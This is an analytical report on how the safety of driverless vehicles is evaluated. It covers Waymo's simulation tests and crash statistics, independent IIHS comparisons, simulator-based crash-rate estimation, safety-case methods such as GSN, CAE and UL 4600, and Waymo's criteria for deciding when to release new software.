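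No human always drives like the model, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it had to respond to someone else's action. It is therefore a much stricter benchmark than the average driver, and closer to the British idea of a careful and competent driver.

Waymo can make the benchmark even stricter by shortening the fixed delay. At 30 mph, a driver who reacts half a second sooner starts braking almost seven metres earlier. Waymo uses a shorter delay for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. This seems sensible because pedestrians and cyclists are easier to hurt, but it also shows that the company sets its own pass mark.

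To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, across all vehicle scenarios combined, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. Waymo compares the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

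Because the scenarios are grouped, good results with cars can't offset bad results with pedestrians. Software can still pass while failing scenarios that an attentive driver would handle. Suppose the driver model crashes in 60 of the 400 scenarios in a group. Software that crashes in 55 passes, even if the model avoids a crash in 20 of those 55. An assessor should ask to see those 20 scenarios.

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix, and the software met the criteria. In one group of scenarios, however, it had more collisions than the previous version. The new version braked early for a crossing pedestrian, whereas the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. The engineers considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes.

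Waymo also tested the selection's coverage against 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each showing what might have happened if the test driver had not taken over. The selection did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the selection covered most conflicts, and added scenarios for the rest. A quarter is still a large share to miss so late in development. The share missing from the next batch of collisions would be more informative, because it would show whether the added scenarios had closed the gap.

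### What makes a simulator credible

A simulator has to reproduce what the sensors detect, how the car moves, how long the software takes to respond, and how other people behave. Waymo mostly uses sensor data recorded on a track. It also slows each part of the software to the 95th percentile of that part's delays on the road. When engineers repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision results for each group rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group.

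Before it starts driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track to check that its simulator's results are accurate as well as consistent. The simulator passes if it predicts at least as many collisions as occur on the track and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one. A simulated car that is further ahead has usually braked less, so these criteria favour a simulator that overstates the risk of collision over one that understates it.

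The check covers only collisions with soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, but 52% of the scenarios involve vehicles. Comparing totals can also hide disagreement. If the simulator predicts ten collisions and ten occur on the track, the two sets may come from different scenarios. A scenario-by-scenario comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Estimating a crash rate

Waymo's scenario tests cannot produce a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe *TeraSim*, an open-source traffic simulator that estimates crash rates. They calibrate the simulated traffic to recordings of real driving, then add rare dangerous actions, such as a pedestrian running across the road against a red light. Each action has a triggering condition and a probability based on real crash data.

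Waiting for rare events would take too long even in a simulator, so the program makes them more frequent and corrects for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once per 100,000 miles in real traffic, and the simulator produces one every 100 miles. Each crash from a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the software crashes in 5 of the 100 cut-ins during 10,000 simulated miles, the estimate is 0.005 crashes per 10,000 miles, or one per 2 million miles. At the real-world rate, engineers would have to simulate 10 million miles to see as many cut-ins. Sun and colleagues say their method reduces the time needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

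The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of events. If real cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the crash rate from cut-ins is also three times as high as estimated. The data are usually poorest for the rarest events.

Sun and colleagues tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. They gave the software the exact position of every surrounding object and the state of every traffic light, so it could not make perception errors. It crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate they used for comparison.

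A complete car could do even worse, because its perception would make mistakes too. But the simulated traffic may have caused some of the crashes by behaving unrealistically. Road testing could check this result with little driving, because if it is right, a test driver would have to intervene every few hundred miles. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, checking a predicted death rate would take as much driving as measuring it directly. Engineers can check only the simulator's predictions of more common events, such as near misses, and must then argue that its predictions of deaths are also sound.

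### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five American urban areas, according to the latest figures on its data page in late November. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes.

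The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so human drivers would have had 55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58 such crashes, and Waymo had 58 − 55 = 3. The rates for each city suggest that two of Waymo's crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

With so few crashes, chance could have changed the result considerably. An exact Poisson interval, the usual method for rare events, gives the range of long-run averages compatible with the observed count. For three crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Relative to 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The table uses the same method for other crashes, treating the human benchmark as exact.

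| Crashes causing | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
| Injury, with one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

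The reduction in serious injuries is clear, but its size is uncertain because the count is so small. If Waymo's true rate equalled the benchmark, 58 crashes would be expected, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be far below one in a trillion. Waymo uses police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it cannot obtain the report in time. If three more cases were confirmed, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

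Errors in the benchmark could matter more than chance. The apparent benefit would disappear only if the benchmark were about 19 times too high for serious injuries, or between five and six times too high for all injuries. If Waymo's true crash rates are at the upper ends of their 95% intervals, the benefit would disappear with a benchmark nearly seven times too high for serious injuries, or nearly five times too high for all injuries.

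### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Companies have to report even very minor automated vehicle crashes to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Of the 736 crashes from all companies that remained after removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, they judged that 22% met this test, including doubtful cases.

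Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The judgements are subjective. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers thought nobody would have reported. If that share also applies to Waymo's 308 excluded driverless crashes, adding back that 16% would bring its total to about 113. Its rate would then be 44% below the human rate, a smaller but still substantial benefit.

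The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper, or 4% according to the IIHS announcement. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. The exact confidence interval runs from 87% lower to almost four times as high, so the figure is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's rate there was higher or lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

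The study did not show a benefit for cyclists. It recorded three crashes between Waymo vehicles and cyclists, a rate 19% higher than the human one, but the interval ranged from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Later data are more reassuring about cyclists, although they come from Waymo itself and use a different benchmark.

### Which crashes remain

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have. The comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to the federal regulator, but it cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human-driven ones.

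Jang used a language model to classify the written reports and compared 2021–2024 crashes with a national sample of police-reported ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.23 to 0.46 times as large depending on the method. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

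Waymo's newer data fit this pattern. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 8% of its injury crashes, compared with 39% in its human benchmark. This only partly confirms the pattern, because both analyses use the same federal reports.

Companies write those reports themselves, which may bias the classification. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified only seven of these from the text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. The reports could mislead human readers, such as the IIHS researchers, in the same way.

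Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes involve one vehicle hitting another from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was in front in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. The scenario tests largely leave out such crashes, because their collision count excludes impacts only to the rear of the car. Kusano and colleagues reason that the attentive driver model would have had the same collision.

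That may not always hold, because a car that brakes harder than a person would is easier to hit from behind. In one TeraSim example, Autoware stopped completely after another car cut in, then moved off so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. There is no sign that Waymo's cars are hit more often than human drivers' cars. Teoh and colleagues found a 40% lower rate, although the interval just includes no difference. Still, testing how a car's braking affects the traffic behind it would address the largest remaining group of injury crashes.

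### Is the benchmark fair?

The average driver is an easier standard to beat than a careful and competent one. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism, that comparing new vehicles full of sensors with an ageing fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is now. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. They would outperform Waymo's cars only if their rate of injury crashes were less than a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely but is possible.

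The criticism about emergency braking is weaker. Waymo points out that this technology prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by only about an eighth. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo also used newer cars as one of its benchmarks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars over 25.3 million miles, and 92% fewer than all cars. However, Waymo had only two injury claims, and it helped to produce the study.

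Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that never reach the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction remains. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so any underreporting of those would make its cars look worse than they are.

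The choice of roads has a larger effect. Waymo excludes motorways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This produces a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.28 police-reported crashes with injury or death per million miles.

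At their human rates, drivers would have about 380 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage in the four cities that both sources cover, instead of about 970. Waymo had about 176, so the reduction would be just over half. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only police-reported ones for human drivers, and it ignores the greater danger of dense city streets. Waymo still has fewer injury crashes under this comparison, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. A body outside the company should therefore check how Waymo weights the streets.

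### Empty cars

Many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers their injury rate regardless of how safely they drive. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo vehicle. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes injury. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

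Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California. If a Waymo car drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile. The difference would be smaller if the ride replaced a trip in a human-driven taxi, since those also drive empty at times.

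Waymo argues that crashes would increase overall only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%. This understates its case, because its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate. They would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### Deaths and other harms

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The human rate in the IIHS study is about 22 involvements in fatal crashes per billion miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had only two, the 95% interval for its rate would extend above the human rate.

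Deaths also need individual examination. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. This avoids arguments about blame, but the total does not show how often better software could have saved someone.

Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars can prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal the kinds of crashes that only an automated vehicle would have.

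Crash counts also omit some kinds of harm. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits someone else, the crash does not count. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too, so the comparison is consistent, but a car that often stops in unusual places could cause more of them than a person does. Crash counts also miss cases in which a robotaxi blocks an emergency vehicle. According to Infobae, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, believes aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. To assess these harms, regulators need records of dangerous or disruptive behaviour as well as crashes.

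### New cities and new software

Waymo combines crashes from many software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes per version to analyse. The total therefore reflects the average performance of past versions, weighted towards recent ones, which drove most of the miles. But an insurer or regulator wants to know how the next version will perform, possibly in a new city.

Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a possible change in risk. It estimates a city's risk by combining the city's own record with the record elsewhere. In the four cities studied, which had about 116 million miles in total, the city's own record received a weight of only 12% to 46%. A new city has no record of its own, so its estimate has to come from other places and from judgements about how similar they are. Waymo's good results in Phoenix are some evidence about Boston, but none of the five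 areas in its published record gets much snow.

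## The safety case as an argument

A company that wants to release a new version in a new city has to combine crash records and scenario tests with hazard analysis, component tests and engineering judgement. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that others can look for gaps in it.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries adopted them after disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, railways after the King's Cross and Clapham accidents, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators set goals and left companies to show how they met them, because detailed rules can fall behind a fast-changing industry.

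### Parts and notations

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings". Its context defines what the words mean and where the claim applies. An argument step explains why the claim follows from narrower claims or from evidence. A step may hold only under certain assumptions (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025, *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*). A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A claim may be false, the evidence may be unreliable, or a step's conclusion may not follow even if everything supporting it is true.

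Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

| Part | In GSN | In CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (ellipse) | The car detects pedestrians in time to stop |
| Context | Context (rounded box) | Wording of the claim, or a note | City streets with limits up to 30 mph |
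| Argument step | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded box) | A car that detects, plans and brakes correctly will yield |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence (rectangle) | Results from 6,000 recorded encounters |
| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked "A") | A further claim beside the argument | The recordings are typical of the city |
| Defeater | A challenge to another element | A counter-claim | The recordings leave out people the car missed |

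GSN and CAE differ mainly in the argument step. A GSN strategy often records only how the engineers divided a claim, for instance "by function". In CAE, the argument is the rule that makes the narrower claims sufficient, so a missing reason is easier to notice. GSN has useful symbols for unfinished work, including a hollow diamond under a claim that still lacks support.

### A case for yielding at crossings

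Suppose that a company wants to show that its driverless taxi fails to yield in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights. "Yield" means stopping or slowing early enough that the pedestrian does not have to change pace. The company divides the claim by function:

- **Detection:** the car detects the pedestrian in time. It missed nobody in 6,000 recorded encounters, so by the rule of three it misses at most 5 in 10,000.
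- **Planning:** once it has detected someone, it plans to yield. It did so in all of 10,000 simulated encounters, which gives a limit of 3 in 10,000.
- **Braking:** the brakes carry out the plan. They worked in all of 15,000 tests, which gives a limit of 2 in 10,000.

The three limits add up to 10 in 10,000, the figure the company wants to claim. The argument has at least three serious defeaters, even though it looks complete.

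The engineers found the 6,000 encounters by searching the car's own log for pedestrians. Anyone the detector missed completely is absent from the log, so the evidence could not have included a miss. The company therefore puts cameras beside several crossings and has people count encounters without seeing the log. In 6,000 new encounters, they find four misses, all of people who stepped out from behind parked vans. The 95% upper limit is now about 15 in 10,000, so the claim fails. The company changes the software to slow the car whenever something blocks its view of the kerb, and then has to repeat the count with the new software.

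Another defeater is that the division by function may omit a function. The car could detect a woman standing at the kerb, classify her as waiting for a bus, and drive past. The planning tests didn't cover this, because every simulated pedestrian was already walking onto the crossing. The company adds a claim about recognising who intends to cross, and programs the car to yield to anyone standing close to a crossing. It also has the roadside observers record every failure to yield, whatever the cause, and counts any intervention by the test driver as a failure. If the repeated count of 6,000 encounters contains no failures, it supports an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on the failure rate of the whole behaviour, even if the engineers have forgotten a function.

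The car also relies on a stored map to know where the crossings are, and the city may paint a new one overnight. To repair the argument, the company could have the cameras detect painted crossings as well, count those missing from the map, and withdraw the cars from an area if there are too many. This is better than narrowing the claim to crossings on the map. The narrower claim would be true, but pedestrians do not know what is on the map, so the broader claim that the car is safe on these streets would lose support. Even with the cameras, a new crossing with worn paint remains a problem, which the company should record as an accepted doubt.

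Two of the three repairs changed how the car drives, and the third added a way to detect crossings. A team that searches for defeaters and changes only the wording of its safety case has probably not searched very hard.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for assessing the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), contains long lists of topics that a team should consider and describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The assessment can also cover the infrastructure, services and maintenance on which the vehicle's safety depends.

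When Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition, it said that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Following the standard in the crossing case should lead a team to ask about maps and hidden pedestrians, but the team would still have to decide for itself whether one failure in 1,000 is good enough.

UL 4600 requires the development team to assess the technical content of the safety case and an independent assessor to check mainly that the case is complete and traceable. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, says that the assessor may work for the same company and that the company may keep the case secret. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without anyone outside it examining the reasoning in the case.

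### Aurora's and Waymo's cases

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the upper levels of its argument. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims come from the company's online framework, and the last column of the table shows where the crossing example might fit.

| Principle | Claim in brief | Crossing example |
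|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is safe in normal operation | It yields at an ordinary crossing |
| Fail-safe | It is safe when there are faults | It still yields if a camera fails |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves safety problems | Someone acts on the count of unmapped crossings |
| Resilient | The vehicle is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | It copes with someone who steps out as a prank |
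| Trustworthy | The company is trustworthy | Observers can report missed pedestrians without fear |

Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. In *The lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*, Aurora (2022) gives about 200 claims for driving with a trained operator on board, almost 500 without one, and about 550 when customers own and run the lorries. Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain that claims about hiring and training operators no longer apply when there is no operator, but others are added, such as the ability to reach a safe stop after a fault. Aurora had to write its own claims for supervised testing because UL 4600 does not cover it.

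Aurora has published four levels of claims but not the evidence for them. Outsiders can therefore notice a missing topic, but they cannot judge how well the evidence supports a claim.

Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo divides hazards into those from the vehicle's architecture, from its driving behaviour and from running the service. For each method it uses to judge safety, Waymo sets an acceptance criterion and argues that the criterion is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the vehicle meets it.

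Each table has columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. The counter-arguments column has to describe an alternative and explain why it was rejected. Waymo also maps which risks each method covers. The collision avoidance tests, for example, cover only conflicts that someone else starts, so other methods have to cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts. This mapping makes it harder to present a good result as evidence about risks that the method doesn't cover.

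Favarò and colleagues published the method but not the completed safety case. They also acknowledge that the quality of the argument does not necessarily reflect the quality of the driving system.

### From the model to its social setting

A company may have separate teams making the safety arguments for the detector and the vehicle, with nobody asking who bears the remaining risk. The University of York's BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") connects three levels of argument. The first is about the model, and follows AMLAS if the model has a specific purpose. It supports an argument about the whole system, which covers hazards, backups, human oversight and what happens outside the intended conditions. The system argument then supports an ethical argument about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.

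In the crossing case, the miss rate belongs at the bottom of the argument, and the way the car slows beside parked vans belongs in the middle. If the detector misses wheelchair users more often than other people, the ethical argument must address this even if the overall rate is within the limit. Habli and colleagues include a claim that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit. A wheelchair user who cannot board the taxi could reasonably dispute that claim.

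Their best example of joining the levels is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. To reduce this hazard, the developers trained the model with a penalty for large changes and gave it information about the previous dose, which lowered the figure to 8%.

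The new figure is still almost three times the clinicians'. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the extra changes helped or harmed patients and whether a doctor would catch the harmful ones. The model's developers cannot settle this from the dose figures alone.

In another example, the system argument can reveal a hazard that model tests would miss. Hospital rules may require a written prescription before a nurse gives an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment even if all its recommendations were correct.

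The BIG argument mainly organises existing methods, and its ethical part is the least developed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical techniques exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, and call for case studies on real systems.

### Templates for AI safety cases

Teams that write every safety case from scratch may leave out different things. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates, developed mainly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It first classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in a case. A claim may assert a property, set a limit on behaviour or concern what a model can do. Arguments include direct demonstration, comparison with another system and reasoning about risk. Evidence ranges from tests and expert judgement to mathematical proofs and data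 from use.

A template arranges these elements into a complete case, and smaller patterns address recurring problems. One pattern is for tasks without an agreed right answer, where a company can argue that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces. Others cover abilities that developers discover only after training, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

The comparison pattern is practical, but it carries over any weakness in the existing process. If nobody knows how often human assessors make serious mistakes, showing that an AI system is no worse than they are does not establish that it is safe. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. This example tests whether the parts fit together, but gives little evidence of how the templates would work for a car or a medical device.

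Developers of general-purpose AI have borrowed the safety case too, mostly to argue about a model's dangerous abilities rather than its use in a particular product. A developer can argue, under one proposal that Habli and colleagues redraw in GSN, that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. Anthropic had published preliminary cases by 2025, but Habli and colleagues described research on such arguments as at an early stage and not yet independently scrutinised. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of that year. These frameworks describe planned tests and safeguards, so they can contribute evidence to a safety case but do not replace one.

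### Do authors only look for support?

The best-known objection to safety cases is that companies write them to persuade. It rests on three premises:

1. The authors work for a company that wants to release the product.
2. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support.
3. People who look for support tend to overlook evidence against their conclusion.

If all three premises are true, a finished safety case will usually make the product look safer than it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of GSN in particular. The first premise is true of almost every company, and the third describes confirmation bias, which psychologists have documented well. A company can do the most about the second, by making the search for defeaters part of building the case.

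Waymo's counter-argument column is one way to do this. Waymo also has safety experts write about methods they did not develop. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. But in the process Favarò and colleagues describe, everyone involved works for Waymo. The process reduces the temptation to defend one's own work, but not the pressure to release the product. Outside audits, such as the one Edge Case announced for Aurora in June 2026, can help counter that pressure if the auditor is independent.

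An author can also fill a counter-argument column with objections that are easy to reject. A company could test its reviewers by hiding known flaws in a copy of the case. If the reviewers find six of ten planted flaws and nine real ones, a rough estimate is 15 real flaws in total, with six still to be found. Six is probably too low, because the real flaws may be harder to find than the planted ones. Even so, a rough figure is better than the reviewers' impression of how thorough they were.

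### Can anyone calculate confidence in a case?

A manager deciding whether to release a product would like to know how likely the safety case's top claim is to be true. The objection to estimating this probability is that confidence in the whole argument has to come from confidence in its parts, and there is no sound general method for combining them.

In the original crossing case, each of the three limits has 95% confidence. The doubt about each could add up to 15%, leaving as little as 85% confidence in the combined claim. In a case with 500 claims, each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is less than 1%. The vehicle could still be safe, because some claims back each other up and others matter little, so simple multiplication cannot produce a useful figure.

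The parts of a safety argument may also be impossible to judge separately. Wolny and colleagues report that another team had this difficulty with AMLAS, which divides the claim that a product is sufficiently safe into claims that the data are sufficiently good and that the model is sufficiently correct. However, how good the data must be depends on how good the model is.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, restricts authors to a few standard kinds of argument step and requires them to give a reason why each conclusion follows from the claims below it. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, until they know of no credible doubt that would change the decision. They record the doubts they have resolved and those they accept.

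In Assurance 2.0, assessors also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose that a safe car would pass a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time. An assessor who was 50% confident that a car was safe would be only 62% confident after it passed. If an unsafe car would pass only 5% of the time, the assessor's confidence would rise to 95%. A test that unsafe cars rarely pass can therefore provide stronger evidence than many easier tests.

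This only partly answers the objection, because the 60% is itself a judgement and the credible doubts include only those someone has thought of. The method's main advantage is that a reviewer can see and challenge the individual judgements, which an overall confidence score would hide.

### When the case becomes paperwork

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's independent Nimrod Review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as a matter of completing documents and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. The manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

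The Nimrod accident is not enough to establish the objection. It plainly shows that people can complete a safety case without seriously examining the product, but a single accident cannot show that this happens often, which the objection also requires. The objection further depends on a completed case making matters worse by giving false reassurance. This is plausible, since an unfinished hazard analysis gives a manager a reason to wait that a thick approved document does not.

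Beuse and Lieu argue that making safety cases mandatory would encourage box-ticking. The concern is reasonable, because the Ministry of Defence required the Nimrod safety case and it became a box-ticking exercise. But Beuse and Lieu wrote for Aurora, which would have to comply with such a law. Without one, a less careful company could choose not to write a safety case.

Linking claims to live data makes a safety case harder to neglect once it is written. One of Aurora's claims is that it measures safety indicators and uses them to monitor safety, and Lee and colleagues propose updating the case automatically as test and monitoring results arrive. Live data also helps keep the case current as real roads change. Koopman (2025) raises this problem in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, noting that the standard definition of a safety case refers to a given operating environment.

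In the crossing example, suppose the fleet meets pedestrians at crossings 1,000 times a day. The limit of 1 in 1,000 then allows about one failure to yield per day. If an update triples that rate, the company should see about six failures in two days. A fleet at the limit would have six or more in two days less than 2% of the time, so the company could suspend the update quickly. But if it takes the failures from the car's own log, it will again leave out the pedestrians whom the detector missed. Live data therefore also need an independent source, such as the roadside cameras or reports from the public.

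### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because the evidence is conclusive. Wolny and colleagues also call the evidence weak, but add that this is true of many software engineering methods, because good experiments are laborious and expensive.

Critics who conclude that regulators should not rely on safety cases must also assume that regulators should rely only on methods proven to reduce accidents. Few alternatives would pass this test either. Accident records cannot easily show whether safety cases reduce accidents, because industries often adopted them after a disaster, together with new rules and new management. Accidents might also have become rarer simply because the disaster was exceptional.

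A smaller experiment could still be informative. Researchers could take products with known design flaws and give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same evidence in ordinary reports. They could then compare how many flaws each group found and how often each wrongly approved a product. Teams that want approval and do not know about the flaws should write the safety cases, because a case written by a neutral researcher would lack the bias that critics worry about.

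## How companies decide to release a product or an update

A safety case sets out the reasons for releasing a vehicle, but people still have to decide whether those reasons are good enough, and decide again whenever the vehicle changes. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that one bad software update can eliminate a fleet's positive risk balance.

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes these decisions. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company reviews its readiness before any new software version, major hardware change, move to driverless operation or significant expansion of the operational design domain (ODD). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo staff, describes the twelve criteria for this review. Each review covers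 one configuration of hardware and software, for one use, in particular places and at a particular scale, so approval for a small fleet in Phoenix would not cover a large one in Boston.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

The criteria fall into three groups: some measure driving, some check whether the safety work is complete, and some track open risks.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
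| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with an attentive driver |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stuck where it should not |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Whether the car passes tests of traffic rules, and how often it breaks the most important ones |
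| Driving | Vulnerable road users | All the results that concern pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | How the car handles scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Completed work | System safety | Whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses and met the resulting requirements |
| Completed work | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
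| Open risks | Cybersecurity | Known weaknesses, rated by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Open risks | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Open risks | Risk management | Risks that are still above "very low" after mitigation, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Open risks | Field safety | New dangers that appear in service |

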